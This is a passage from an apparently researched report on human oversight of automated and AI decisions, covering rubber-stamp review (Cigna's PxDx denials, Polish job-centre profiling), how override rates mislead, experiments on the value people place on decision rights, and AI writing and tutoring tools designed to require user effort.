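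The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, and its margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This rules out a halving of deaths under the checklist as Ontario's hospitals used it, but not a modest benefit. If the observed drop were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the operations after adoption.

Compliance figures can't settle the dispute over poor use versus a weak checklist, because a coordinator in the operating room, often one of the nurses, decided whether the team had completed the list. A tick looks the same whether the team talked through the risks or someone read the items aloud while the surgeon was scrubbing. Outside observers could have distinguished the two explanations. Without them, both remain plausible and may each be partly right.

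### Job seekers in Poland

In welfare offices, the computer often proposes a decision, and overriding the computer means changing that decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, the software scored the answers, and the profile determined what help the person could apply for. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. People in the third profile could apply for very little help.

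GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the final authority. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, so some of those who deferred to it may not have trusted it.

HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, which is probably part of the explanation. But GISWatch also describes staff who treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some who adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. If they adjusted it by choosing different answers during the interview, the log would contain no override, and they would look the same in it as officials who never questioned the result.

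*How context matters* (2025), a more recent study of the Polish system, criticizes earlier research for concentrating on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on automated decisions. It argues that policy, the organization, professional norms and the technology also affect how well staff oversee such a system. The Polish evidence supports this broader view, because training officials to think more critically would have achieved little while the rules discouraged them from acting on their conclusions.

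### Claim reviews at Cigna

The most extreme published figures on review time come from the US health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna system called PxDx checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis. If a patient's test or procedure was not listed for their diagnosis, the system flagged the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off.

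According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took about ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The Hospitalist reports that when members sued in California, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". Cigna declined to answer ProPublica's detailed questions, and did not explain in its reply how a doctor could examine a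 claim in 1.2 seconds.

All the pressures on the imaginary clerk are present here, though the evidence about blame is thinner. Cigna's medical directors handled a huge volume of PxDx cases, and the company sent them a monthly scorecard of how many they had cleared. Patients rarely challenged errors, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna judged his $350 blood test medically unnecessary. He lost his first appeal and won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test.

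Cases that doctors handled one at a time had speed targets too. A later ProPublica investigation, republished by PNHP, a physicians' campaign group, found that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 showed a target of four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Colleagues told Debby Day, a Cigna doctor whom the company had threatened to dismiss, that they could not do a good job in that time.

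Proper review would have been expensive. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, but 20,000 hours at four minutes each, which is about 60 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more medical directors.

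None of these figures measure how many of the denials were wrong. A list of accepted tests might be right nearly all the time, in which case opening every file would change few decisions. But then the company should defend the denials with checks of the list's accuracy, since a signature that took 1.2 seconds adds no support.

### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose two benefits offices use different software, and reviewers in both change 1% of its decisions.

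| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions by the software | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Decisions that reviewers changed | 100 | 100 |
| Changed decisions that had been wrong | 80 | 80 |
| Share of the software's errors caught | 80% | 8% |
| Errors left among the approved decisions | 20 of 9,900 (0.2%) | 920 of 9,900 (9.3%) |

The override rate is the same, and so is the share of overrides that were justified, but reviewers in office A catch ten times as large a share of the errors. A manager who sees only the overrides can't tell the offices apart. The missing fact is how often the software is wrong. Once the manager knows that, there is a simple limit:

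share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

In office B, the reviewers could have caught at most 1% / 10% = 10% of the errors, however good their reasons were. In office A, the limit is 100%, so we can't tell from the override rate alone whether review was excellent or absent.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a higher override rate is not necessarily better. If reviewers in office B changed 10% of decisions at random, their override rate would match the software's error rate, but they would fix about 100 errors and overturn about 900 correct decisions.

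The best way to separate justified agreement from rubber-stamping is to have a second reviewer decide a random sample of approved cases again without seeing the software's answer. Among 300 approved cases, the reviewer should find about 28 errors in office B and most likely one or none in office A. The reviewer needs enough time. Some cases have no clear right answer, so a few disagreements would be normal even with perfect review.

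Managers can also plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as a research vendor did with a dangerous command in a coding tool. If reviewers treat planted errors like real ones, those in office A would catch about 40 of 50, and those in office B about four. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking this catch rate over time, along with review times and how the override rate compares with the machine's measured error rate. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate isn't reviewing, but that goes too far when the operator has reviewed few cases. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, there is about a 90% chance that a perfect reviewer would find nothing to override in 100 cases.

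Review times help detect rubber-stamping mainly at the extremes. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who spends five minutes on a case may or may not have read it. Written reasons help if they refer to the case and if reviewers have to give them for agreement as well as disagreement. Managers should also find out what happened to people who disagreed, because if each override led to a meeting with a supervisor, a low override rate may reflect fear of the meeting. If the software gets worse, for example after a faulty update, reviewers who are examining cases should start overriding it more.

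### Does a legal duty of human review help?

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. They defer to wrong advice and often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Second, the policies legitimize flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every decision. If the algorithm later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its output. Ford School (2025)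 reports that Green has also pointed to the tight schedules and heavy caseloads that human overseers face.

This complicates the earlier account of blame, because a clerk may be blamed for departing from the system in everyday work and then for following it once a scandal breaks.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

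The Polish case fits this argument. The rules made it hard for staff to correct a profile, and action by other institutions ended the system. Campaigners persuaded the country's human rights commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that the law introducing the profiles violated the constitution. The government dropped the profiles in 2019.

But human review sometimes works. Green acknowledges a counterexample from De-Arteaga and colleagues, who studied staff who screen calls about possible child abuse in Pennsylvania. When a software fault produced wrong risk scores, the screeners were less likely to follow them. They had other information about the families and were authorized to act on it.

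Others blame how organizations set up review. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) argues that policymakers should stop carelessly adding a person to automated systems and should regulate the person and machine together. A framework by Sterz and colleagues, summarized in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), gives four conditions for an effective overseer: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the intent to do the job well. Cigna's doctors had the formal power to refuse a denial, but the reported system gave them neither the patient's file nor the time to read it.

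*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists remedies, including manageable workloads, having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the recommendation, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that if a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the organization shouldn't put the case in a review queue and should instead let the machine act alone within preset limits. The reviewer's decision also has to take effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an advisory review can record a rejection without blocking the action.

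These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work in real organizations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the four-condition framework was proposed without an empirical test. The reply to Green also disagrees with Green less than it seems to, because Green asks for that kind of evidence before an agency relies on human review. They differ mainly on what to do when an organization won't fund that evidence. If a law requires a signature on every case, an organization can easily comply without reviewing the cases carefully.

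Sampling takes the least reviewer time of the remedies. The 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 claims would have been enough for four-minute reviews of 1,500 claims chosen at random. If 5% of those denials had been wrong, the company could have estimated the error rate to within about one percentage point and corrected the list. The other 298,500 claims would have had no individual review, which state laws may not allow, but they received little review as it was, an average of 1.2 seconds each.

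## Priced choices: what people give up to keep the decision

A decision right is the authority to make a choice, which is separate from the work of making it well. Cigna's doctors exercised that authority by signing each denial, but they did almost none of the judging. People who avoid the work may still want the authority, and in several experiments they gave up money to keep it.

### Measuring the value of a decision right

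A decision right is usually useful, which makes it hard to tell whether people also value it for its own sake. A manager who chooses the supplier can pick the one that suits her, so she has a reason to keep the decision even if deciding gives her no satisfaction. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the two motives in four steps.

1. Participants played in pairs, as a principal and an agent. Whoever held the decision right chose a version of a project and paid for effort, and more effort made success more likely.
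2. The principal stated what she would do if she kept the decision. She also set the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand the decision over.
3. At exactly that minimum, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Each option then amounts to a lottery with known payments and known chances.
4. In a later part of the experiment, she valued the two lotteries separately, with no decision attached to either. For each, she stated the certainty equivalent, the sure payment she considered equally good.

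A principal who cares only about the payments should value both lotteries the same, because she was indifferent between them. If she held out for a better lottery before giving up the decision, the difference is what the right itself was worth to her:

intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of delegating − certainty equivalent of keeping control

Suppose a principal can keep a decision or delegate it to an agent. If she keeps it, she has a 60% chance of $18 and a 40% chance of $6, after subtracting the cost of her effort. She will delegate only if the agent's effort gives her at least an 80% chance of $17, with $8 if the project fails. She later values the first lottery at $12 and the second at $14, both a little less than the average payment because she dislikes risk. At the 80% minimum, she is indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, even though delegating gives her a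 lottery worth $2 more. Keeping the decision is therefore worth $2 to her, or 16.7% of the value of the lottery she gets by keeping it.

The payments are invented, but the average premium in the experiment was also 16.7%. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its usefulness, and they gave up more for it when the stakes were higher. Their preference for control was therefore not limited to cases where it cost them almost nothing, although even the higher stakes were laboratory sums.

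The method depends on people setting the minimum carefully, because someone who set it too high by mistake would look like someone who valued the right to decide. "Effort" in this experiment also meant choosing a number that had a price, not thinking hard. The premium therefore shows that people will pay to make the decision themselves, but it doesn't show that they will put in the work to decide well.

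### Betting on oneself

People may also keep control because they overrate their own ability. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, separated this overconfidence from a desire for control by asking participants for their beliefs before offering them any choice.

According to the 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues, students saw each question of a ten-question logic quiz for 15 seconds and estimated their chance of answering it correctly. They did the same for the questions in a partner's quiz. They then made ten choices between two bets, each worth $20. One paid if they got a particular question right, and the other paid if their partner got a different question right. The screen showed them their two estimates again. A student who had given herself 50% and her partner 60%, and still bet on herself, was knowingly giving up a tenth of $20, or $2 on average.

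The researchers drew the questions at random, so people with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. With the participants' actual estimates, people who wanted only money would have done so 56.3% of the time. The participants bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. Overconfidence thus explains about two thirds of the excess over 50%, and the rest is the control premium, the money people give up to have their payment depend on themselves.

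People favored betting on themselves mainly when it cost them little. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, though their estimates justified doing so only 53.8% of the time. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. On average, they gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 per choice, or 8% to 15% of what the bets earned them.

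Participants varied widely around the average. Of the 69 whose choices followed a consistent rule, 45 never clearly gave up money to keep control or to avoid it. Another 18 paid to keep it, and six paid to avoid it. Many of the 45 still showed a mild preference for control by betting on themselves when their two estimates were equal.

Some of what looks like overconfidence in the quiz may be a preference for control. To reward honest estimates, the researchers paid participants either according to their own answer or by a random lottery, depending on the estimate. Anyone who disliked leaving things to chance could raise their estimate to make payment by their own answer more likely. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) describes a person who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task but would rather bet on that than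 on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. A researcher who inferred her beliefs from that choice would call her overconfident.

The reminders on the screen may also have restrained people, who seem to pay more for control when nobody shows them what it costs. In the working paper, 22 students chose between the questions without estimating any probabilities, and they bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. The published article reports the same figure as its main result and compares it with a prediction of 56.4%.

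People may also keep the decision because they know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's. Owens and colleagues gave some participants the partner's own estimate, the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly. The results were inconclusive, because the average premium per person did not fall but the effect across all choices together almost vanished (0.4 percentage points).

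Everyone took the quiz whichever bets they chose, so betting on the partner did not let them avoid it. The premium is therefore evidence that people want control for reasons that have little to do with effort. But these participants kept control over what determined their pay, which is not quite the same as the authority to make a decision.

### Forecasts that people can adjust

Many people refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether a little control would change their minds. Participants used nine facts about each high school student to predict the student's percentile on a math test. They could be paid based on their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

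In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could instead replace ten of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

Refusing the model probably cost participants about $1 each. The bonus was $5 for an average error of up to five percentiles and fell by $1 for every further five, so the model's average error of 17.5 earned $2. An error of 24.5, the average among people who relied on their own forecasts in a later study, would have earned $1. But this dollar is not a control premium like the one in the quiz experiment, because participants knew the model's average error but not their own, and many may have expected to beat it.

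People apparently wanted a say in the forecast more than the power to correct it. In a second study, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, 71% by up to five and 68% by up to two. Those limited to two percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. If people had mainly wanted to correct what the model missed, the larger limits should have been more popular.

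The third study, with 818 participants, measured both satisfaction and performance. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to ten percentiles, or adjust them freely. People who used the forecasts unchanged only had to look at them, yet they were the least satisfied, even though they made significantly smaller errors than people who could adjust freely. Users usually complain about designs that add work, but these participants were more satisfied when they had more to do.

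After seeing their results, participants chose a method for a second round of ten forecasts.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to ten percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People chose their own method, so differences in ability may explain part of these gaps. People who could make only limited adjustments did about as well as the model alone (p = .33), so their judgment did not clearly improve or harm the forecasts. Limited control helped by getting people to use a model that forecast better than they did.

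The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised use of the person's forecasts from 21% to 41% and use of the model's from 46% to 69%. People seem to dislike being bound by any imperfect source.

Researchers can measure this reluctance in money by varying the payment for handing over the decision. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) used a menu of such choices in *Measuring preferences for algorithms*. In an invented example, a correct estimate of your own pays $10, while a correct estimate by the algorithm pays $8 in the first row, $9 in the second, and so on up to $14. Someone who thinks the algorithm is exactly as accurate as they are, but switches to it only at $12, has turned down an extra $1 per correct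 answer to keep control. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that information about the algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, at least at some payment levels. Part of the reluctance therefore comes from doubt about the algorithm, which evidence can reduce.

### An AI that advises, coaches or takes over

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. They traded colored chips whose private values differed from player to player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, in random order, with a different kind of AI help available in each.

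- The advisor recommended a move, which the player could send, change or ignore.
- The coach commented on a move after the player had drafted it, so it was a form of answering first.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

All three used the same AI model, and players could take any turn without help. Afterwards, they said which kind of help they would want if they played again. The table also gives the change in the group's total gains compared with groups without AI in an earlier experiment, in percentage points of the largest possible gain.

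| Help | Would want it again | Change in group gains | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 | .89 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 | .51 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 | .033 |
| None | 21% | – | – |

People liked the advisor best, but groups gained most with the delegate. The second finding is less certain than the first because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. After the usual correction, the delegate's p-value rises to .10.

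Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", meaning that players with the advisor or the coach watered down good suggestions. The coach's results fit this explanation. Only 30.5% of players changed their offer after the coach commented on it, and players kept their initial decision to accept or reject somebody else's offer 96% of the time.

The advisor's results fit less well. When players asked it for an offer, they sent 70.6% of its suggestions unchanged. Accepted trades that began with AI help were about as numerous in advisor games as in delegate games and created almost as much value (3.20 against 3.29 per trade). The difference was larger for trades that players proposed without AI, which were worth 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. The delegate may have set an example of bolder trading that other players copied, or stronger bargainers may have been more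 inclined to play by hand when the alternative was a delegate. Either explanation could hold even if being able to change the AI's offer did little harm.

The preference for the advisor was also not a priced choice. Choosing it for an imaginary future game cost nothing, and the instructions deliberately left out how good the AI was, so nobody knowingly gave up money for control. Waiting for the AI took on average about ten of the 60 seconds in each turn, which left less time to consider the advisor's suggestion or the coach's comments. The shorter time may have made the coach look worse than it would in unhurried work.

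### Choices people would rather hand over

People are willing to hand some decisions to AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Participants were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving mental health, physical health or professional work. They were less willing when they thought automation would make a task less fulfilling. In their own words, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some oversight or the final say. The survey asked about imagined situations, so it shows where people expect to want control, not what they would give up to keep it.

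Some people find deciding itself a burden. One player in the bargaining game chose the delegate because "I prefer that someone else make the decision", and six people in the quiz experiment gave up money so that their pay would depend on a partner.

People also hand over decisions to avoid blame. Owens and colleagues cite experiments in which people use a human intermediary to shift the blame for a harmful decision. An AI might work even better for this, because it cannot object or testify against whoever used it, or it might work worse, because everyone knows who switched it on.

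These motives fit into one comparison. Let v be the value a person places on holding the decision, g the expected gain from deciding it themselves instead of leaving it to the AI (negative if the AI is better), c the work of deciding, and b the blame they would escape by handing it over. They should keep the decision when

v + g > c + b

Suppose a manager values making any decision herself at $20, and her AI tool would choose $10 better than she would (g = −10). Keeping a decision is then worth $10 to her, before counting effort and blame. Planning the office party takes $5 worth of effort and carries no blame, so she keeps it (10 > 5). Choosing whom to lay off takes $30 worth of effort, and she would pay $200 to be able to tell her colleagues that the system made the selection. She therefore hands that decision over (10 < 230), though it is the one that most needs human judgment. A taste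 for control can't be relied on to keep people involved in such decisions.

### Wanting the right without the work

People who avoid checking AI output and people who pay to stay in charge seem to want opposite things. One possible explanation for both is that people value having the final say more than doing the judging. There are four possible arrangements, depending on whether the person or the AI does the judging and which of them has the final say.

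| | The person does the judging | The AI does the judging |
|---|---|---|
| **The person holds the decision** | the coach, or no AI at all | the advisor, when the person sends its suggestion unchanged |
| **The AI holds the decision** | a person prepares the case and the AI decides it | the delegate |

The largest group of players preferred the advisor, which lets them make the final decision with a click. This suggests that they wanted to keep the decision without doing all the judging themselves. Players who cared only about saving effort should have preferred the delegate, and those who wanted to do the judging should have preferred the coach or no AI. The forecasting experiments also support this explanation, since the option to adjust by two percentiles attracted nearly as many people as the option to adjust by ten. So do the survey answers that favor letting AI carry out the work while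 people keep authority over it.

Other results fit poorly. Players who wanted either the coach or no AI made up 37%, nearly as many as wanted the advisor. Those who wanted no AI had found the game less demanding than the rest (2.71 against 3.39 on a scale of mental effort), so perhaps the work hardly bothered them. In the forecasting study, people who had no work to do were less satisfied than people who could make adjustments. Experienced users of coding agents who automatically approve every action have given up both the work and the right to decide each step, although they can still interrupt the agent.

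People might also value control because they want to have had a part in the result. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes this and uses it to explain the findings on adjustable forecasts. Making a small change would satisfy that wish, but approving someone else's work unchanged would not. The bargaining players who kept sending the advisor's offers unchanged had the final say but no part in writing the offers, so a wish for authorship can hardly explain why they would want the advisor.

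None of these experiments put separate prices on the right to decide and the work of deciding for the same people. Effort discounting studies put a price on avoiding mental work, but they use memory tasks in which participants have no decision to keep or give up. A direct test would offer AI users two menus of payments. The first would measure the most they would pay to be able to overrule the AI, and the second the least they would accept to form their own view before seeing its answer. The reconciliation would hold for a user who would, for example, pay $1.50 to be able to overrule the AI and demand $1 to form a view first. It would fail for someone who would pay nothing to overrule the AI, or who would willingly form a view for free.

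### Control in name only

If people mainly want to keep the decision, a designer can satisfy them by giving them very little control. People who could change the model's forecasts by at most ten percentiles were as satisfied as people who could change them freely. A good rating for an adjustable AI tool is therefore almost no evidence of whether its users could correct a serious error.

Suppose a model forecasts the percentile ranks of ten students. Eight forecasts are off by five percentiles and two are off by 60, so the average error is 16. A perfect judge who may move each forecast by up to two percentiles can reduce the average error only to 14, and the two bad forecasts are still off by 58. If the judge may instead replace any two forecasts, the average error can fall to 4.

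In the forecasting experiments, tight limits on how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts helped because the model was usually better than the participants. Such limits are sensible when people know nothing that the model doesn't, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that they are dangerous when people have information the model lacks. A teacher who knows that a student missed half the year through illness needs to be able to move a forecast by 40 percentiles, not two.

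On this evidence, designers can give people real control without losing much acceptance. The option to replace half of the forecasts outright was about as popular as the option to adjust all of them slightly (73% against 76%), and only the first lets a person undo a large error.

People with an unlimited power to overrule an AI can still have little control over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. According to the paper, an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. For example, a hiring manager who picks freely from an AI's shortlist of three may feel in charge, but she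 had no say in excluding the 200 applicants she never saw.

The advisor in the bargaining game carries the same risk. It was the most popular kind of help, and players sent most of its offers unchanged. That did no harm where the AI bargained better than they did, but liking the advisor would not have protected them if its offers had been bad. Researchers could plant errors to test whether users can notice and reverse a large mistake.

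## Comparisons of designs: what makes effort tolerable

People can accept or reject an AI's output with one click, but judging it first takes work, which they may resent. Some designs add effort without detectably increasing frustration. Studies that compare several designs on the same task suggest why, though most are short and some are very small.

### Engage-to-Unlock

In October 2026, Su and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a test of Engage-to-Unlock, a writing tool that withholds one of its AI's features until the user has done some thinking. They had 398 people each write an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day workweek, based on summaries of four sources.

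The tool's assistant had two modes. In guiding mode, it helped people develop and assess their own ideas but would not write for them. In direct mode, it wrote text on request. Software analyzed each draft as it grew and filled a progress circle, half for a clear position and half for a supporting argument. When the circle was full, a banner announced direct mode, but the assistant stayed in guiding mode until the person switched.

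- The unaided group (99 people) wrote without AI.
- The standard group (98) had direct mode from the start.
- The unlock group (107) began in guiding mode and earned direct mode by filling the circle.
- The matched group (94) also began in guiding mode. Each member was due to get direct mode after the same delay as a particular member of the unlock group, whatever their own draft contained.

Afterwards, everyone worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

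| Average per person | Standard | Unlock | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The way AI support was provided disrupted the flow of my writing" (1–7) | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.12 |
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Total minutes | 45.5 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Messages sent to the AI | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied word for word from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
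| Flawed passages detected and correctly diagnosed | 38% | 44% | 45% |

The unlock group rated the writing as more effortful than the standard group did (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). Yet the groups did not differ significantly in frustration, time pressure, disruption, satisfaction with the essay or total time. In the meta-analysis of effort and frustration, each extra point of effort went with about 0.85 points of frustration. At that rate, the unlock group's frustration would have been about 0.58 points higher than the standard group's.

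The experiment could have missed a rise of that size, because finding no significant difference does not prove that two groups are equal. The published figures for disruption show how much room remains. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the unlock and standard groups is

1.96 × √(1.66² / 107 + 1.75² / 98) = 0.47

where 1.66 and 1.75 are the standard deviations of the two groups' answers. The observed difference was 0.08, so the true one could be anywhere from 0.39 points less disruption to 0.55 points more. The results rule out a large rise in annoyance but not a modest one.

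Participants also had less reason to object than ordinary users would. They earned $30 for about an hour and had no other work waiting. Each person saw only one version, so nobody compared the gate with instant access to the same assistant. The researchers had also blocked copying between the tool and other windows, which made it hard to use another chatbot, whereas a student at home could open one within seconds. The experiment therefore measured how participants rated the gate and, to some extent, how they behaved with it, but not whether they would choose it over an alternative.

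In the unlock group, 98 of the 107 people earned direct mode, but only 46 of them used it. Perhaps people who had formed an argument no longer wanted the AI to write for them. Or they may have simply left the default alone, as many people do, because using direct mode required a deliberate switch. The matched group supports the second explanation. Of its 60 members who got direct mode, a similar share (33) used it, even though 38 of the 60 had not yet written a position and an argument when it became available, and 16 of those 38 had written nothing.

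### What the gate did and didn't improve

The unlock group was no better at finding flawed passages. Once its members had detected a flaw, they named the right type 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the standard group. But this counts only the flaws that people detected, and the two groups may have detected different ones. Dividing the share correctly diagnosed by the share correctly named gives the share detected:

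unlock: 44.2% / 90.4% = 49%

standard: 38.3% / 78.1% = 49%

Both groups missed about half of the flaws. The help people received while writing contained no planted errors, so the experiment doesn't test whether the gate reduces overreliance on that help. It shows that people may tolerate a demanding first step, and that they then copy less of the AI's text.

The faster judging is harder to explain. Su and colleagues suggest that thinking early prepared people for the passages, while the standard group had put that thinking off. But the unaided group had done all its own thinking and still took 21.0 minutes. People may instead have had a rough idea of how long the session should last and hurried the second task after a long first one. That doesn't fit well either, because the matched group wrote for just as long as the unlock group and then judged more slowly.

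The matched group was meant to test whether it matters that the gate responds to the user's progress. Its members reported about as much effort and disruption as the unlock group, so responding to progress brought no detectable gain in comfort over a timer. But the comparison is flawed. A fault stopped the timer after 20 minutes, so 14 of the 94 people never got the direct mode they were due. Another 12 finished before their scheduled time, and eight had been matched with someone who never unlocked it. The researchers also recruited this group separately, after the others, so its members may have differed from the start.

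Both groups could use the guiding assistant while direct mode was closed, so the matched group had something useful to do during its delay, unlike participants in the meal experiment, who waited thirty seconds idly. A delay may be tolerable when people have something useful to do, and the gate experiment cannot separate that benefit from the gate's own.

### Six frictions in one chatbot

Chen and Gero found much more annoyance. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words: one without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that each added a different friction to every exchange. After each answer, participants rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Their sense of ownership averaged 2.00 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot.

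| What the chatbot did | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|
| Replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Required prompts of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Replied with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Showed its reply for 15 seconds each time the user moved a slider | 1.21 |
| Asked users to draft their own reply before it gave one | 1.04 |
| Showed its reply only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 |

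All six frictions increased workload, writing time and ownership. But ownership differs from acceptance, and it rose most (by 2.71) when people wrote without AI. Writing with any of the six chatbots also took longer on average than writing without AI. One participant said of the slider version, "I just wrote it myself," and someone who wants a short paragraph could reasonably close such a chatbot and write it alone.

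The 20-word rule raised frustration the most of any friction, and the slider raised it almost as much. Having to draft a reply first raised it less than a third as much, even though drafting takes thought. The difference may lie in what people got in return. One participant complained that writing 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off", whereas those who drafted a reply got comments and then a fairly complete answer.

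That generous answer may have undone some of the benefit. Drafting first was the only friction that did not significantly improve people's memory of what they had written. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea and then adopted the AI's prose without working through it. So a design can be tolerable partly because it lets people stop thinking early.

Users disagreed about the chatbot that only asked questions. One participant found it "pretty helpful" because the questions suggested what to think about. Another, who had already chosen an argument and wanted facts to support it, was frustrated to get more questions. Asking only questions can therefore help someone who is still looking for a position but obstruct someone who already has one. When the researchers asked participants to design their own chatbot, many wanted to switch between questions and direct help.

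Some people met the rules without doing the thinking. One padded prompts with strings of single letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted the AI's earlier replies into new prompts. Judging only by prompt length would have misidentified both as careful users.

Several differences could explain why these frictions annoyed people more than Engage-to-Unlock did. They applied to every exchange, while Engage-to-Unlock had one gate per essay. Participants had also used the ordinary chatbot in the same session, which made the extra work easy to notice. And a rule that doubles the time for a 60-word answer may seem reasonable in a long report. With 24 people and one short task per design, the study is better evidence of how a friction can go wrong than of how the six rank.

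*Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asked people questions about a character they were interpreting but left the writing to them. They reported less burden, and their motivation rose. The questions may have made it easier to get started, which suggests that a design can offset the effort it adds by removing a different difficulty.

### Interrupting only vague questions

*HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on of the same name for a chatbot that helps programming students. The researchers designed it after students complained about extra steps that came on a fixed schedule. They had first had 44 students learn web programming with a chatbot. For some, every other message came with a menu or written feedback meant to make their question more specific. Several found these steps annoying, especially once they felt they no longer needed them, and one said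 the feedback soon became repetitive.

The researchers then made the interruption depend on how specific the question was. HelpCoach checks whether a student has named both the knowledge they need and the kind of help they want, such as a hint or an example. "Error?" names neither, while a request for an example of how to build a list names both. HelpCoach rates every question with up to three stars, but it shows a menu for revising the question only if the question is vague. Students can skip the menu by pressing a button.

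In a study, 40 students received the same training in asking good questions, then half used HelpCoach and half used the chatbot alone. In the second programming task, 65% of the HelpCoach group's first drafts were specific, compared with 34% in the other group. HelpCoach users gave a median rating of 3 out of 7 to the statement that the tool was distracting.

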